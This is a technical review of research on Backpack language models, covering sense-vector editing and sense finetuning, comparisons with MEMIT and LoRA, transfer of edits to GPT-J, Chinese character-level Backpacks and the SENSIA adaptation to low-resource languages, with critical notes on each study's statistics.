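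The football sample is the clearest of the three, because the sentence needs a team name and the model supplied the new one. The first MacBook sample is ambiguous. The word "but" could introduce HP as the MacBook's maker or as a competitor with a different strategy, which an unedited model might well mention too. Hewitt and colleagues don't print the unedited model's continuations of the same prompts, so we can't tell how much the edit changed.

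*Backpack Language Models* calls the experiment a qualitative proof of concept and reports no success rate. The researchers chose the names and samples themselves. They didn't test how often the edited model favors "HP" over "Apple", whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded, or whether the model gets worse at anything else. A few dozen names with a few prompts each would have been enough for a first estimate.

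The architecture also limits a successful edit of this kind to affecting predictions after "MacBook" has appeared. Given a prefix about Apple's laptops without the word "MacBook", the model would be as likely as before to write "MacBook", because the sense vectors of "Apple" and the embedding of "MacBook" haven't changed. To reverse the association in both directions, an editor would also have to change the sense vectors of "Apple" and "HP".

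The formula also needs a single embedding for each company, so a name that the vocabulary splits into several tokens would need a different method. The edit also replaces one word association with another without representing how the words are related. A sense vector of "MacBook" may make "Apple" more likely because Apple makes the MacBook, because Apple advertises it, or because the two words appear in the same headlines. The projection transfers all of these associations to "HP" together.

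## Can a few sense vectors be retrained from a single example?

For the edits described so far, a person had to choose which sense vectors to change and how. In 2024, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues automated both steps with a method called sense finetuning. Someone writes one simple statement, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and a program picks about ten sense vectors and trains them on it. This worked much better than ordinary finetuning when the rest of the model had to stay almost unchanged. But the gains were modest, and under the strictest limit the edited Backpack still failed about two thirds of the tests.

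### The rules

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues call the simple statement a canonical example. It consists of a prefix, one or two continuations, and a loss that expresses a preference about them. The model gets one example of each behaviour, and the test then uses more complex text. The edited model must also predict ordinary web text almost as well as before:

(average loss after editing) / (average loss before editing) ≤ 1 + ε

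The loss may rise by a factor of at most 1 + ε, with ε set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. For the Small Backpack, which has a perplexity of 20.1, the largest ε allows perplexity to rise to about 20.16 and the smallest to about 20.1006.

Later work shows why such a cap is useful. Many tests of editing check only the edited facts and a few related ones. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports results for five combinations of model and editing method, each after 1,000 consecutive edits. Three scored no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, even though every edit still counted as a success.

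An edit can stay under a cap on average loss and still do damage in rare contexts. If it doubled the loss on one passage in 100,000 and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by only about 0.001%. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues therefore also wrote "hard negatives", texts in which an edit might wrongly apply.

### Six datasets

| Dataset | Canonical example | What counts as success in the test | Training examples | Test examples |
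|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | The capital gets at least 20% | 119 | 583 |
| Company | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | The CEO's name gets at least 5% | 86 | 403 |
| Stereoset | "An aspect of researchers is coldhearted" (to be made less likely) | The stereotype gets less than 0.1% | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| Gender | "The nurse said", then "she" or "he" | The two probabilities are within a factor of 1.5 | 20 | 360 |
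| Hard syntax | "The pilots screen", not "The pilots screens" | The correct form is at least 16 times as likely | 240 | 360 |
| Temporal | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | A name from her Wikipedia entry gets at least 5% | 76 | 486 |

The thresholds for facts are low because several continuations can be reasonable. After "The capital of Mauritius is", a writer might continue with "the" or "near" before giving the name.

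For Romania, the training text is the single sentence in the table. The test text is a paragraph that praises the country's culture, describes the architecture of its "vibrant capital city", and stops just before the capital's name. Test paragraphs for countries average about 110 tokens, compared with ten for the training sentences. GPT-4 wrote the test paragraphs and was instructed to make it clear that the capital's name was coming next. The test therefore measures whether an edit generalizes from a template to fluent prose, but not how well it works across the full range of what people write about Romania.

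Hewitt, Chen and colleagues chose the training settings on one set of examples, then used them to train and test on a separate set. Training made at most ten passes through the examples and stopped while the model was still within the cap.

### Choosing the sense vectors

The program scores every sense vector c by how much more weight it gets in the canonical example than in ordinary text:

importance(c) = Σ_t α_tc − λ × (average of Σ_t α_tc over ordinary passages)

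The first sum runs over the tokens of the continuation, and α_tc is the contextualization weight of c when the model predicts token t. If the example has two continuations, the program adds the weights for both. The second sum runs over every position in a passage of web text. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues usually set λ to 1,000, which heavily penalises sense vectors that the model uses often.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sense vector of "is" has a weight of 0.8 in the example "The capital of Nauru is" and an average total of 0.5 in ordinary passages. Its importance is 0.8 − 1,000 × 0.5 = −499.2. A sense vector of a rare word piece in "Nauru" might have a weight of only 0.3 in the example but an average total of 0.0001 elsewhere. Its importance is 0.3 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2, so it ranks far higher. The program avoids the "is" vector because changing it would affect almost every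 text.

The program looks only at where the weight goes, not at what a sense vector encodes, and leaves training to change the vector's scores.

For each example, the program selects the 5 to 12 sense vectors with the highest importance, then trains the vectors selected for all the examples together. With 8 vectors for each of 119 countries, it trains up to 952 vectors, or about 730,000 numbers. For Stereoset, with 9 vectors for each of 1,053 examples, it can train more than 1 per cent of the model's 804,112 sense vectors.

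Each selected vector gets its own correction, and everything else stays frozen, including the contextualization network, the embeddings and the shared network.

### What training does to a sense vector

Because a Backpack is log-linear, we can write down the update. Let y be the token that the model should predict, let c be a selected sense vector with weight α, and let b be the sum of all the other weighted sense vectors. The model's output is then o = αc + b. If E_w is the embedding of token w, the loss is

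L = −log p(y) = −E_y · o + log Σ_w exp(E_w · o)

Differentiating with respect to o gives −E_y from the first term and Σ_w p(w) E_w from the second. The second result is the average predicted embedding, in which each token's embedding counts in proportion to the probability the model gives that token. Call it Ē. The weight α doesn't depend on c, so a change in c changes o by α times as much:

∇_c L = −α (E_y − Ē)

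Gradient descent moves c in the opposite direction by some step size η:

c ← c + η α (E_y − Ē)

The sense vector moves towards E_y, the embedding of the right answer, and away from Ē, the average embedding weighted by the model's current predictions. As the model's probability for the right answer approaches 1, Ē approaches E_y and the update shrinks to zero. Sense vectors with more weight in the example change more. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues point out that this is much like how word2vec trains its vectors.

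The update also affects other tokens. The score that c gives any token w changes by η α E_w · (E_y − Ē), so tokens whose embeddings resemble that of y tend to get higher scores too.

The gender dataset uses a different loss, the absolute difference between log p(he) and log p(she). If "she" is more likely, the loss is (E_she − E_he) · o, because the normalising term is the same for both words and cancels. The update becomes

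c ← c + η α (E_he − E_she)

This moves the sense vector along the difference between the two pronouns and leaves out the average over the rest of the vocabulary. It is more precise than deleting a whole sense vector.

This account leaves out a penalty in the full training loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's predictions on ordinary text move away from the original ones. The experiments also used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each number in the update separately, so the actual steps follow these directions only approximately.

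### The capital of Nauru

The vocabulary has no single token for "Nauru". When Hewitt, Chen and colleagues trained on "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the program selected sense vectors of the token "aur", which is part of the name. "Yaren" is also split, into "Y" and "aren", and training raised the scores that the selected vectors give to both tokens.

Whenever the contextualization network later puts weight on those vectors, "Y" and "aren" become more likely than before. This helps in a paragraph that mentions Nauru, at the point where the name of its capital should appear. But the vectors belong to "aur", not to Nauru, so they would have the same effect after any other word containing that piece, unless the network gave them a low weight there. Such words are rare, so the problem would barely change the average loss, and a cap on that loss would do little to prevent it.

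The edit also doesn't encode the concept of a capital. The network weights the edited vectors based on the context, and if it also gives them weight in a sentence about Nauru's president, "Y" will become more likely there too.

### Results on the Backpack

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues ran the test on the 170-million-parameter Backpack from 2023. They compared sense finetuning with full finetuning, which trains every parameter, and with LoRA, a popular method that trains far fewer. LoRA leaves a table of parameters M unchanged and trains only two smaller tables, Q and R, whose product QR is added to M. Both alternatives had the same KL penalty, and for each method the researchers chose from 25 random combinations of settings.

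Under the strictest cap, a factor of 1.00001, success rates changed by these percentage points:

| Dataset | Success before editing (%) | Full finetuning | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 9.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Company | 3.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Stereoset | 76.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Gender | 9.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +12.0 |
| Hard syntax | 56.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.6 |
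| Temporal | 23.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Average | 29.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +4.8 |

Gender and hard syntax account for more than three quarters of the total gain. Their gains are too large to be due to chance, since each figure is an average of ten runs with a standard error of about one point. Sense finetuning gained an average of 1.6 points on the other four datasets.

One likely reason is that these two tasks require smaller changes. Reducing the ratio between "she" and "he" from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1 requires changing the difference between their logits by about 0.7. Raising a capital's probability from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent requires raising its logit by about 5.5 relative to everything else, which is more likely to disturb other predictions.

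No method helped much on the temporal dataset. Even under the loosest cap, the largest gain was 1.1 points, from full finetuning. GPT-4 wrote the training text for each entity, a paragraph of about 137 tokens that Hewitt, Chen and colleagues expected to be noisy. The answers are names from Wikipedia. If the paragraph doesn't contain the name, moving sense vectors towards its words can't teach the model that name. The poor results may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the method.

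With the middle cap, the average gains were 6.0 points for sense finetuning, 0.8 for full finetuning and 0.6 for LoRA. With the loosest cap, they were 8.6, 5.7 and 3.4 respectively, and full finetuning did slightly better than sense finetuning on hard syntax, companies and temporal facts. The advantage of sense vectors is therefore greatest when the model is allowed to change least.

The figures depend on how well the search for settings went. For companies, sense finetuning gained 1.6 points under the strictest cap but only 0.6 under the middle one. Any model that satisfies the strictest cap also satisfies the middle one, so a better search would have found a gain of at least 1.6 points under the middle cap.

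The small model was still unreliable despite these gains. After the strictest edit, it passed 12.5 per cent of the country tests and about 21 per cent of the gender tests.

### Does the edit spread too far?

The hard negatives for countries describe a city other than the capital. For example, one mentions Japan and its traditional temples, and the correct continuation is "Kyoto". For Stereoset they are dictionary definitions of the groups, and for hard syntax they are ordinary sentences with the same subjects and verbs. An edit did harm if it increased the loss on the correct continuation.

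Sense finetuning did the most harm of the three methods. The average loss on hard negatives started at 24.8, and sense finetuning raised it by 2.2 under the loosest cap and 0.4 under the middle one, with no measurable increase under the strictest. LoRA raised it by at most 0.3, and full finetuning slightly reduced it.

Almost all the harm occurred on two datasets. Under the loosest cap, the loss rose from 51.9 to 59.1 on Stereoset's definitions and from 58.1 to 63.5 on the hard syntax sentences. The Stereoset result makes sense because training pushes sense vectors away from a stereotyped word, which can also lower the scores of related words needed to define the group.

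The gender edits did no measurable harm on the hard negatives. In these examples, the text has already used a pronoun for the person, as in a sentence about a nurse and "her steady hands", and the model has to choose a matching one. The 2023 debiasing experiment did not test this. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model can still copy the earlier pronoun, whose sense vectors haven't changed. In ordinary Transformers, both LoRA and full finetuning made pronouns less consistent.

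### MEMIT and ordinary Transformers

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of ordinary Transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared full finetuning and LoRA with MEMIT, a 2022 method for editing facts. MEMIT first finds a change to an internal vector, at the last token of the fact's subject, that would make the desired answer likely. It then adjusts the feed-forward networks in several layers so that they produce this change.

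LoRA did best on average across the Pythia models under the middle cap. MEMIT did poorly, but it normally needs the subject marked, and the task provided only a prefix and a continuation. When the researchers marked the subject, MEMIT's gain on the largest Pythia rose from 2.7 to 21.0 points for countries, from 1.7 to 21.8 for companies and from 7.3 to 32.2 for gender. It still failed on hard syntax and Stereoset.

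These gains are far larger than those from sense finetuning, although the largest Pythia has about 40 times as many parameters as the Backpack and MEMIT had extra information. There are no MEMIT results for the Backpack, so we can't say which method would work better on the same model. For someone who wants to correct facts in an existing Transformer and can mark each fact's subject, MEMIT looked like the better choice even in 2024.

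### Passing the edit to a larger model

A small Backpack that knows few capitals is of limited use, so Hewitt, Chen and colleagues used it to correct the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which has no sense vectors. They had already described the idea in a 2023 workshop paper, *Teaching language models with canonical examples*.

For each possible next token w, they add the change in the Backpack's log-probability to GPT-J's:

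log p_new(w) = log p_GPT-J(w) + β (log p_tuned(w) − log p_original(w)) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, if finetuning made a token four times as likely in the Backpack, GPT-J's probability for that token is also multiplied by four before the constant is applied. The researchers kept β as close to 1 as the cap allowed. GPT-J's own parameters don't change, but the two models must divide text into the same tokens, which is why the researchers chose GPT-J.

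The tuned and original Backpacks have identical contextualization weights, so their logits differ only by the contributions of the edited sense vectors. If a prefix contains none of the edited tokens, the difference is zero and GPT-J's predictions don't change. The shared weights also save time, because the program runs the Backpack's Transformer once and repeats only the final sum.

The average gains in success, in percentage points, were:

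| Cap on loss | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J plus Backpack edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 1.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 1.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The combination was the best method only under the strictest cap, where it led on every dataset except the temporal one. Its largest gain there was 11.9 points, on hard syntax. It also caused no measurable harm on the hard negatives.

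LoRA's narrow lead under the middle cap comes from the companies dataset, where it gained 16.6 points and the combination gained 1.0. On the other five datasets, the combination gained 6.6 points on average and LoRA gained 4.0. A large model seems better than a small Backpack at learning new names from single examples, while the Backpack seems better at adjusting the balance between words.

The comparison somewhat favours the Backpack. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues chose from 25 combinations of settings for sense finetuning but only 10 for the methods applied directly to GPT-J, and they found every method highly sensitive to these choices. They also ran the Backpack with 32-bit numbers and GPT-J with 16-bit numbers, which have only two or three significant digits. If training stored GPT-J's parameters in 16 bits, rounding could have erased the tiny changes that the strictest cap permits.

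### How the result stands in 2026

The rival methods date from 2021 and 2022, and later research suggests that finetuning was stronger than people thought. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes its poor reputation to flawed implementations. A corrected version that trains only selected parts of the model did better than leading editing methods and worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that another finetuning method stayed accurate when it made up to 100 edits at once from free-form text. Neither result overturns the comparison on the Backpack, where the cap was unusually strict, but choosing better which parameters to train might narrow the gap.

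Failure to generalise remains an open problem in model editing. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes it as widely reported, but argues that it is not inevitable.

As of late 2026, no one outside the original group appears to have repeated sense finetuning or tried it on a larger Backpack. Hewitt's website lists the 2024 paper as a preprint. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* cites the 2024 paper, but in its own steering experiments it strengthens sense vectors by a fixed factor instead of training them.

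In the closest later test, Skianis and colleagues selected sense vectors automatically but did not train them. For each of 20 professions, they removed the sense vector with the largest gap between its scores for "he" and "she". In a standard 170-million-parameter Backpack, this reduced the average difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" from 1.74 to 1.20. Perplexity changed by less than 0.004, so loss rose by a factor of at most about 1.00005, which would satisfy the middle cap. They didn't measure in how many sentences the two probabilities ended up within a factor of 1.5 of each other, so we can't tell how much of sense finetuning's success on gender required training.

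## Do Backpacks work in languages other than English?

Sense vectors are easiest to read and edit when a word is a single token, as most common English words are. Hewitt and colleagues trained only English Backpacks and listed other languages as untested. Since then, one group has trained Backpacks from scratch on Chinese, and another has adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. The Chinese models predict text roughly as well as Transformers of a similar design, and edits to single characters have some effect on whole words. The evidence from the adapted models is much weaker, because most of their test scores are close to chance.

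### Characters instead of words

In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Hao Sun and John Hewitt made each Chinese character a token. Most modern Chinese words have at least two characters, so they have no sense vectors of their own. The word for "computer", for example, combines the characters for "electricity" and "brain", and the model has a set of sense vectors for each character but none for the whole word.

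In a compound like this, the characters at least hint at its meaning. Loanwords use characters for their sound instead, so the word for "sofa", *shafa*, begins with the character for "sand". Idioms usually have four characters, which stand for the main objects or actions in an old story. "Drawing legs on a snake", for example, means spoiling something by adding to it.

The Chinese words for "sofa" and "beach" both begin with the character for "sand", which has the same 16 sense vectors in each word. The model has to store what it needs to write about furniture somewhere among these vectors and those of the second character in "sofa". The contextualization network then has to give more weight to those vectors in "sofa" and to others in "beach".

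Some sense indices specialised anyway. Sense 10 mostly completes words. For the character meaning "sky" or "day", it favours the character that completes the city name Tianjin, and for "enter" it favours characters that complete "march" and "attack". Sense 12 of "sky" favours "early", "night" and "wake up", which are related in meaning. But sense 12 of "enter" favours "must", "blanket" and "whirlpool", which have no obvious connection to it.

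### How well do the Chinese models predict text?

Sun and Hewitt trained two Backpacks, each with a matching Transformer, on 14.3 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles, news, and questions and answers. Each Backpack's contextualization network had one fewer layer than the matching Transformer, to offset the parameters that a Backpack uses to compute its weights and the first stage of its sense network.

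Besides perplexity, the evaluation included a cloze test of 4,827 passages, each at least 150 characters long. The model has to fill in the last significant word, which has two to four characters.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Correct on first guess (%) | Correct within three guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack Micro | 27M | 16.25 | 2.98 | 7.46 |
| Transformer Micro | 18M | 16.66 | 2.44 | 5.51 |
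| Backpack Small | 134M | 9.18 | 4.16 | 10.6 |
| Transformer Small | 104M | 8.87 | 4.27 | 10.42 |

These perplexities are per character, so we can't compare them with the English ones. The Micro Backpack did slightly better than its Transformer, but the Small Backpack's perplexity was 3.5 per cent higher than its Transformer's. The English Backpacks' advantage over their Transformers also shrank as the models grew, but they never did worse. The reversal in Chinese may not mean much, because the Micro Backpack had 50 per cent more parameters than its Transformer and the Small Backpack had only 29 per cent more.

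The two Small models are practically tied on the cloze test, differing by about five passages on the first guess. The paper's claim that Backpacks are significantly more accurate on this test holds only for the Micro models, and most clearly when a model gets three guesses. The scores are low partly because the test is hard. Four Chinese models that, unlike these, can read the text on both sides of a gap got only 4.5 to 7.3 per cent of the words right on the first guess.

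The Backpacks were harder to train. Sun describes two failed attempts in *Nano Backpack Language Model on Chinese Characters*, the student project that preceded the paper. In one, the gradients, which determine the size of each training update, grew out of control. In the other, Sun mistakenly added a normalisation step before the logits, so the model was no longer log-linear. The working version adds the output of the sense network's first stage directly to every sense vector from the second stage. Larger batches also made training steadier, presumably because a few bad texts have less influence on each update.

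Sun expected characters to need more sense vectors than words do, because characters also have to encode how to build words. Halfway through training, a Micro Backpack with 64 sense vectors per character had a perplexity of 15.10, compared with 17.46 for one with 16. But using 64 also roughly doubles the size of the model, if the sense network has the dimensions that Sun gives. It doubled the training time from 2.5 days to 5, while the Transformer took 1.5 days.

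### Do characters add up to words?

Someone who wants to edit "computer" needs the word to behave as a unit. Sun and Hewitt looked for this behavior in the contextualization weights. Suppose that, at one sense index, a word's first character has a weight of 0.06 in one sentence and its second has 0.14, so their shares of the word's weight are 30 and 70 per cent. In another sentence, the weights might be 0.03 and 0.07. The word's total weight is then half as large, but the shares are the same.

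If the shares never changed, the word would have sense vectors of its own. Let α_s be the weight on character s of the word, A the sum of these weights, and r_s = α_s / A the character's share. Then

Σ_s α_s C(x_s)_ℓ = A × Σ_s r_s C(x_s)_ℓ

If the shares were constant, the sum on the right would depend only on the word, and A would be a non-negative weight that depends on the context. The word would then behave exactly like a single token in an English Backpack.

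Sun and Hewitt tested 326 words in seven short prompts, such as "The meaning of 'WORD' is" and "I think WORD". For each sense index, they measured how far the characters' shares moved from their average:

| Type of word | Number of words | Within 10% (%) | Between 10% and 20% (%) | More than 20% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 120 | 69.53 | 26.61 | 4.06 |
| Loanwords | 102 | 60.60 | 29.64 | 9.76 |
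| Idioms | 104 | 84.94 | 13.94 | 1.20 |

The shares stayed within 20 per cent of their average in about 96 per cent of cases for compounds, 90 per cent for loanwords and 99 per cent for idioms. Individual words differed a lot. The shares for "university" stayed within 10 per cent at all 16 indices, but those for "lonely" moved by more than 20 per cent at nine of them.

Sun and Hewitt had expected steady shares for words whose meaning doesn't follow from their characters, because the model would have to build that meaning the same way each time. Idioms fit this explanation, but the shares for loanwords varied the most, even though their characters have nothing to do with their meaning. In the student project, Sun had used different prompts and ranked loanwords as steadier than compounds, so the order of these two groups is uncertain.

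The test also has no baseline of neighbouring characters that don't form a word. Their shares might be steady too, if the contextualization network sets weights partly by position, so we can't tell whether the model treats words as units or just treats neighbours alike. The "20%" could also mean either a fifth of a character's average share or 20 percentage points. If it means points, the test is easier for idioms to pass, because each of their four characters has an average share of only 25 per cent, which leaves less room for it to vary.

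Word similarity tests provide some evidence against the idea that these shares produce a word's meaning. If they did, weighting the characters' sense vectors by the model's own weights should represent a word better than a plain average. Sun tried this with the weights the model computes when it reads the word alone. For the Small Backpack, weighting lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.379 to 0.324 on the Wordsim-240 set and from 0.491 to 0.364 on Wordsim-297.

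The published similarity scores use only plain averages of character vectors. The best sense index of the Small Backpack scored 0.384 and 0.426 on the two sets, while the Transformer's embeddings scored 0.225 and 0.334. The Micro Backpack beat its Transformer on Wordsim-240, with 0.335 against 0.164, but lost on Wordsim-297, with 0.226 against 0.271. Vectors that word2vec's CBOW model learned for whole words scored far higher, at 0.561 and 0.626, because averaging characters keeps some of a word's meaning but loses much of it.

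The paper labels these scores Spearman correlations in its text but Pearson correlations in the results caption. Pearson correlations compare the ratings themselves rather than their ranking. The student project used Pearson throughout. The choice affects all the models in the comparison, so it probably doesn't change which one did best, but it makes comparing these scores with the English Spearman scores unsafe.

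### Reducing gender bias through single characters

Written Chinese has separate characters for "he" and "she", so Sun and Hewitt could measure bias with the same ratio as in the English experiment, where 1 means no preference. They put each profession word into five prompts and removed one sense vector from one character of the word. For "soldier", they edited the character that means "arms". For comparison, they removed a gender direction from the same character's embedding in the Transformer.

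| Word | Transformer | Transformer, gender direction removed | Backpack | Backpack, sense 15 halved | Backpack, sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 70.32 | 55.55 | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| Police | 20.93 | 20.47 | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor | 6.58 | 6.19 | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher | 2.45 | 2.40 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

Removing the sense vector reduced the excess over 1 by 64 per cent for "soldier" and 63 per cent for "police", about as much as the best English edit. The reduction was only 20 per cent for "actor" and 28 per cent for "teacher". The edited Backpack still made one pronoun, on average, 21 times as likely as the other after "soldier". For "teacher", it remained more biased than the unedited Transformer.

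Four words with five prompts each are a small sample, and the ratio is unstable. In Sun's student project, the unedited Transformer had a ratio of 521.90 for "soldier", and the Backpack had 27.31. A few prompts with extreme probabilities can produce a gap this large. The drop from 58.13 to 21.34 is more reliable than either ratio alone, because it compares the same model on the same prompts.

Editing a character also affects every other word that contains it. In the student project, editing "arms" reduced the ratio for "paratrooper" from 8.76 to 6.78, along with the ratio for "soldier". This helps when the words share a stereotype, but the edit would also affect words in which the character has nothing to do with people.

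No single sense index held the gender bias for every word. Sun and Hewitt found that reducing sense 3 worked well for "police" but not for other words. To their surprise, removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. They suggest that their models were too small, or trained too briefly, to concentrate information about gender in one sense index.

The paper is inconsistent about which sense was edited. The method section says that sense 3 contributed the most bias and that the edit reduced it, but the results are for sense 15. The student project used sense 3 throughout, so the method section probably kept a number from an earlier model. The results also list a character that isn't part of the word for "teacher", while the student project has the right one. Neither error changes the measured ratios, and someone repeating the experiment would have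 to find the biased sense again anyway because the numbering is arbitrary.

### Emphasising half of a word

In a Chinese word with several characters, one character can be emphasised over the others, which isn't possible in a single-token English word. The word for "beach" combines the character for "sand" with one for a beach or shoal. Sun and Hewitt multiplied one character's weight by four, then rescaled the weights to keep the word's total contribution the same. For example, if both characters had a weight of 0.1, emphasising "sand" would change its weight to 0.16 and the other character's to 0.04.

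Emphasising "sand" made the character for "sprinkle" 2.13 times as likely as before, "particle" 1.74 times and "castle" 1.42 times. The probability of "sea" fell to 0.62 of its original value, and that of "bask" to 0.61. Emphasising the other character made "bask" 1.48 times as likely and "sea" 1.24 times, while the probability of "sprinkle" fell to 0.54 of its original value. The generated sentences changed in the same way. The unedited model wrote that there were many people on the beach. With "sand" emphasised, it wrote about large and small dunes, and with the other character emphasised, it wrote about people fishing by the sea.

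The effects all go in the expected direction, but Sun and Hewitt chose the nine characters and report these ratios for only one word. The method also depends on the characters having relevant meanings. Emphasising the character for "sand" in the word for "sofa" would serve no purpose, and Sun and Hewitt have no way to edit words whose characters only represent sounds. They expect this to be a problem in Korean, which has many borrowed words of this kind.

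### Adapting an English Backpack

Training a Backpack from scratch takes a lot of text, which many languages lack. In January 2026, Cruz and colleagues proposed instead adapting an existing English Backpack with a method called SENSIA, which continues the model's training on English sentences paired with translations. For each language, they collected up to two million pairs from OPUS, a public collection of translated text, and used another model to filter out pairs whose sentences differed too much in meaning. The adapted models keep GPT-2's English vocabulary.

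SENSIA combines three losses. The sense loss is meant to give a sentence and its translation similar mixtures of sense vectors. The program averages the weighted sums of sense vectors over all the tokens in a sentence and scales the result to a length of 1. It does this for a batch of 64 sentence pairs, which gives English vectors u_1 to u_64 and target-language vectors v_1 to v_64. The probability of matching English sentence i with its own translation is

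p_i = exp(u_i · v_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i · v_j / τ)

The temperature τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in cosine. If a sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with its translation and 0.6 with each of the other 63 candidates, p_i is about 46 per cent. The loss is the average of −log p_i, taken both from English to the target language and in the other direction. Training to reduce this loss makes sentences more similar to their translations and less similar to the other candidates.

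The context loss applies the same formula to the contextualization network's final vector for the last token of each sentence. The language-modelling loss is the usual next-token prediction loss, computed only on the target-language sentences. Without it, the model could learn to match translations but not to generate text.

Training has three phases, and the weights on the losses shift gradually from one phase to the next:

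| Phase | Share of training (%) | Sense loss | Context loss | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 20 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Joint | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In the polish phase, Cruz and colleagues freeze the sense vectors and the layer that computes their weights, so that fluency training doesn't undo the alignment. The rest of the Transformer and the output embeddings keep changing, so a frozen sense vector's effect on predictions can still change.

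### A different account of the sense weights

The description of SENSIA doesn't quite match the Backpack of 2023. In the model of Hewitt and colleagues, the weights for each sense index add up to one across the prefix. In the equations of Cruz and colleagues, the 16 weights of each token add up to one instead, and they depend on the lengths of the sense vectors:

π_tk = exp(‖s_tk‖ / 0.7) / Σ_m exp(‖s_tm‖ / 0.7)

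Here s_tk is sense vector k of the token at position t. Its length is fixed, so these weights would be the same in every sentence. But the same paper describes an attention layer that computes the weights from context. Most likely, the model predicts text with the 2023 weights and uses the length-based weights only to help build the sentence vectors for the sense loss.

Another passage, in an appendix, describes the sum of sense vectors as passing through the Transformer before it reaches the output. If the model worked that way, its predictions would no longer be log-linear in the sense vectors, so it's worth checking the code before editing an adapted model. Cruz and colleagues don't edit any sense vectors, so we don't know whether the edits that work in English still work after the adaptation.

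The adapted models rely on the weights on their sense vectors. Giving all 16 vectors equal weight raised the loss on Swahili from 2.98 to 10.10, and using only the most heavily weighted vector for each token raised it to 8.77. Results were similar for the other languages.

### Matching translations and answering questions

The alignment losses worked as intended. Cruz and colleagues tested the models on FLORES-200, a set of professionally translated sentences, by searching for the nearest sentence in the other language. For most of the languages, this was the right translation about 97 per cent of the time. Since the training losses reward exactly this kind of matching, the result shows that the models can match new sentences, but not that they understand them. When *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* applied SENSIA to an ordinary model with added sense vectors, matching accuracy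 reached 98.8 per cent while reading comprehension stayed at 23 per cent, below chance.

Three multiple-choice benchmarks test understanding more directly. In XCOPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. In XStoryCloze, it picks the right ending to a short story, and in Belebele, it answers questions about a passage. Guessing scores 50 per cent on XCOPA and XStoryCloze, which offer two choices, and 25 per cent on Belebele, which offers four.

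Cruz and colleagues compared SENSIA with three other ways of making a small model for a language. One was ordinary finetuning of the English GPT-2 on the same target-language text. Another, dense alignment, matches the internal vectors of translated sentences without using sense vectors. The third, Goldfish, is a family of small models that other researchers trained from scratch on a gigabyte of text in a single language. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

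| Benchmark | Language | Finetuning | Dense alignment | Goldfish | SENSIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Estonian | 47.6 | 47.6 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| XCOPA | Indonesian | 48.4 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 51.6 |
| XCOPA | Swahili | 52.8 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| XCOPA | Turkish | 51.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| XStoryCloze | Indonesian | 50.8 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| XStoryCloze | Swahili | 51.6 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
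| Belebele | Estonian | 25.2 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Belebele | Indonesian | 23.4 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Belebele | Swahili | 24.9 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| Belebele | Turkish | 26.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

SENSIA scored higher than finetuning in all ten tests, by 3.56 points on average, and higher than dense alignment in all ten, by about 2.3 points. It was within 1 point of Goldfish in seven tests, ahead by slightly more than 1 point in two, and 6.8 points behind on XCOPA in Indonesian.

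### How much of the gain is real?

The finetuned models averaged 50.0 per cent on XCOPA and 25.0 per cent on Belebele, which is exactly chance. SENSIA averaged 53.4 and 29.3 per cent. So these tests detect a little learning in the SENSIA models and none in the finetuned ones. The benchmarks don't explain the low scores, since BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent on XStoryCloze in Indonesian.

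The paper gives no margins of error, but we can estimate them. The scores are consistent with 500 questions per language in XCOPA, 1,511 in XStoryCloze and 900 in Belebele. With that many questions, a model that guessed would score within 4.4 points of chance on XCOPA, 2.5 on XStoryCloze and 2.8 on Belebele 95 per cent of the time. SENSIA beat chance by more than these margins in eight of the ten tests, all except XCOPA in Estonian and Indonesian.

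Few of the differences between methods on individual tests exceed these margins. The average differences are more reliable because they pool all ten tests. Their standard error is roughly 0.8 points, so a gain of 3.56 points, or even 2.3, is unlikely to be due only to the choice of questions.

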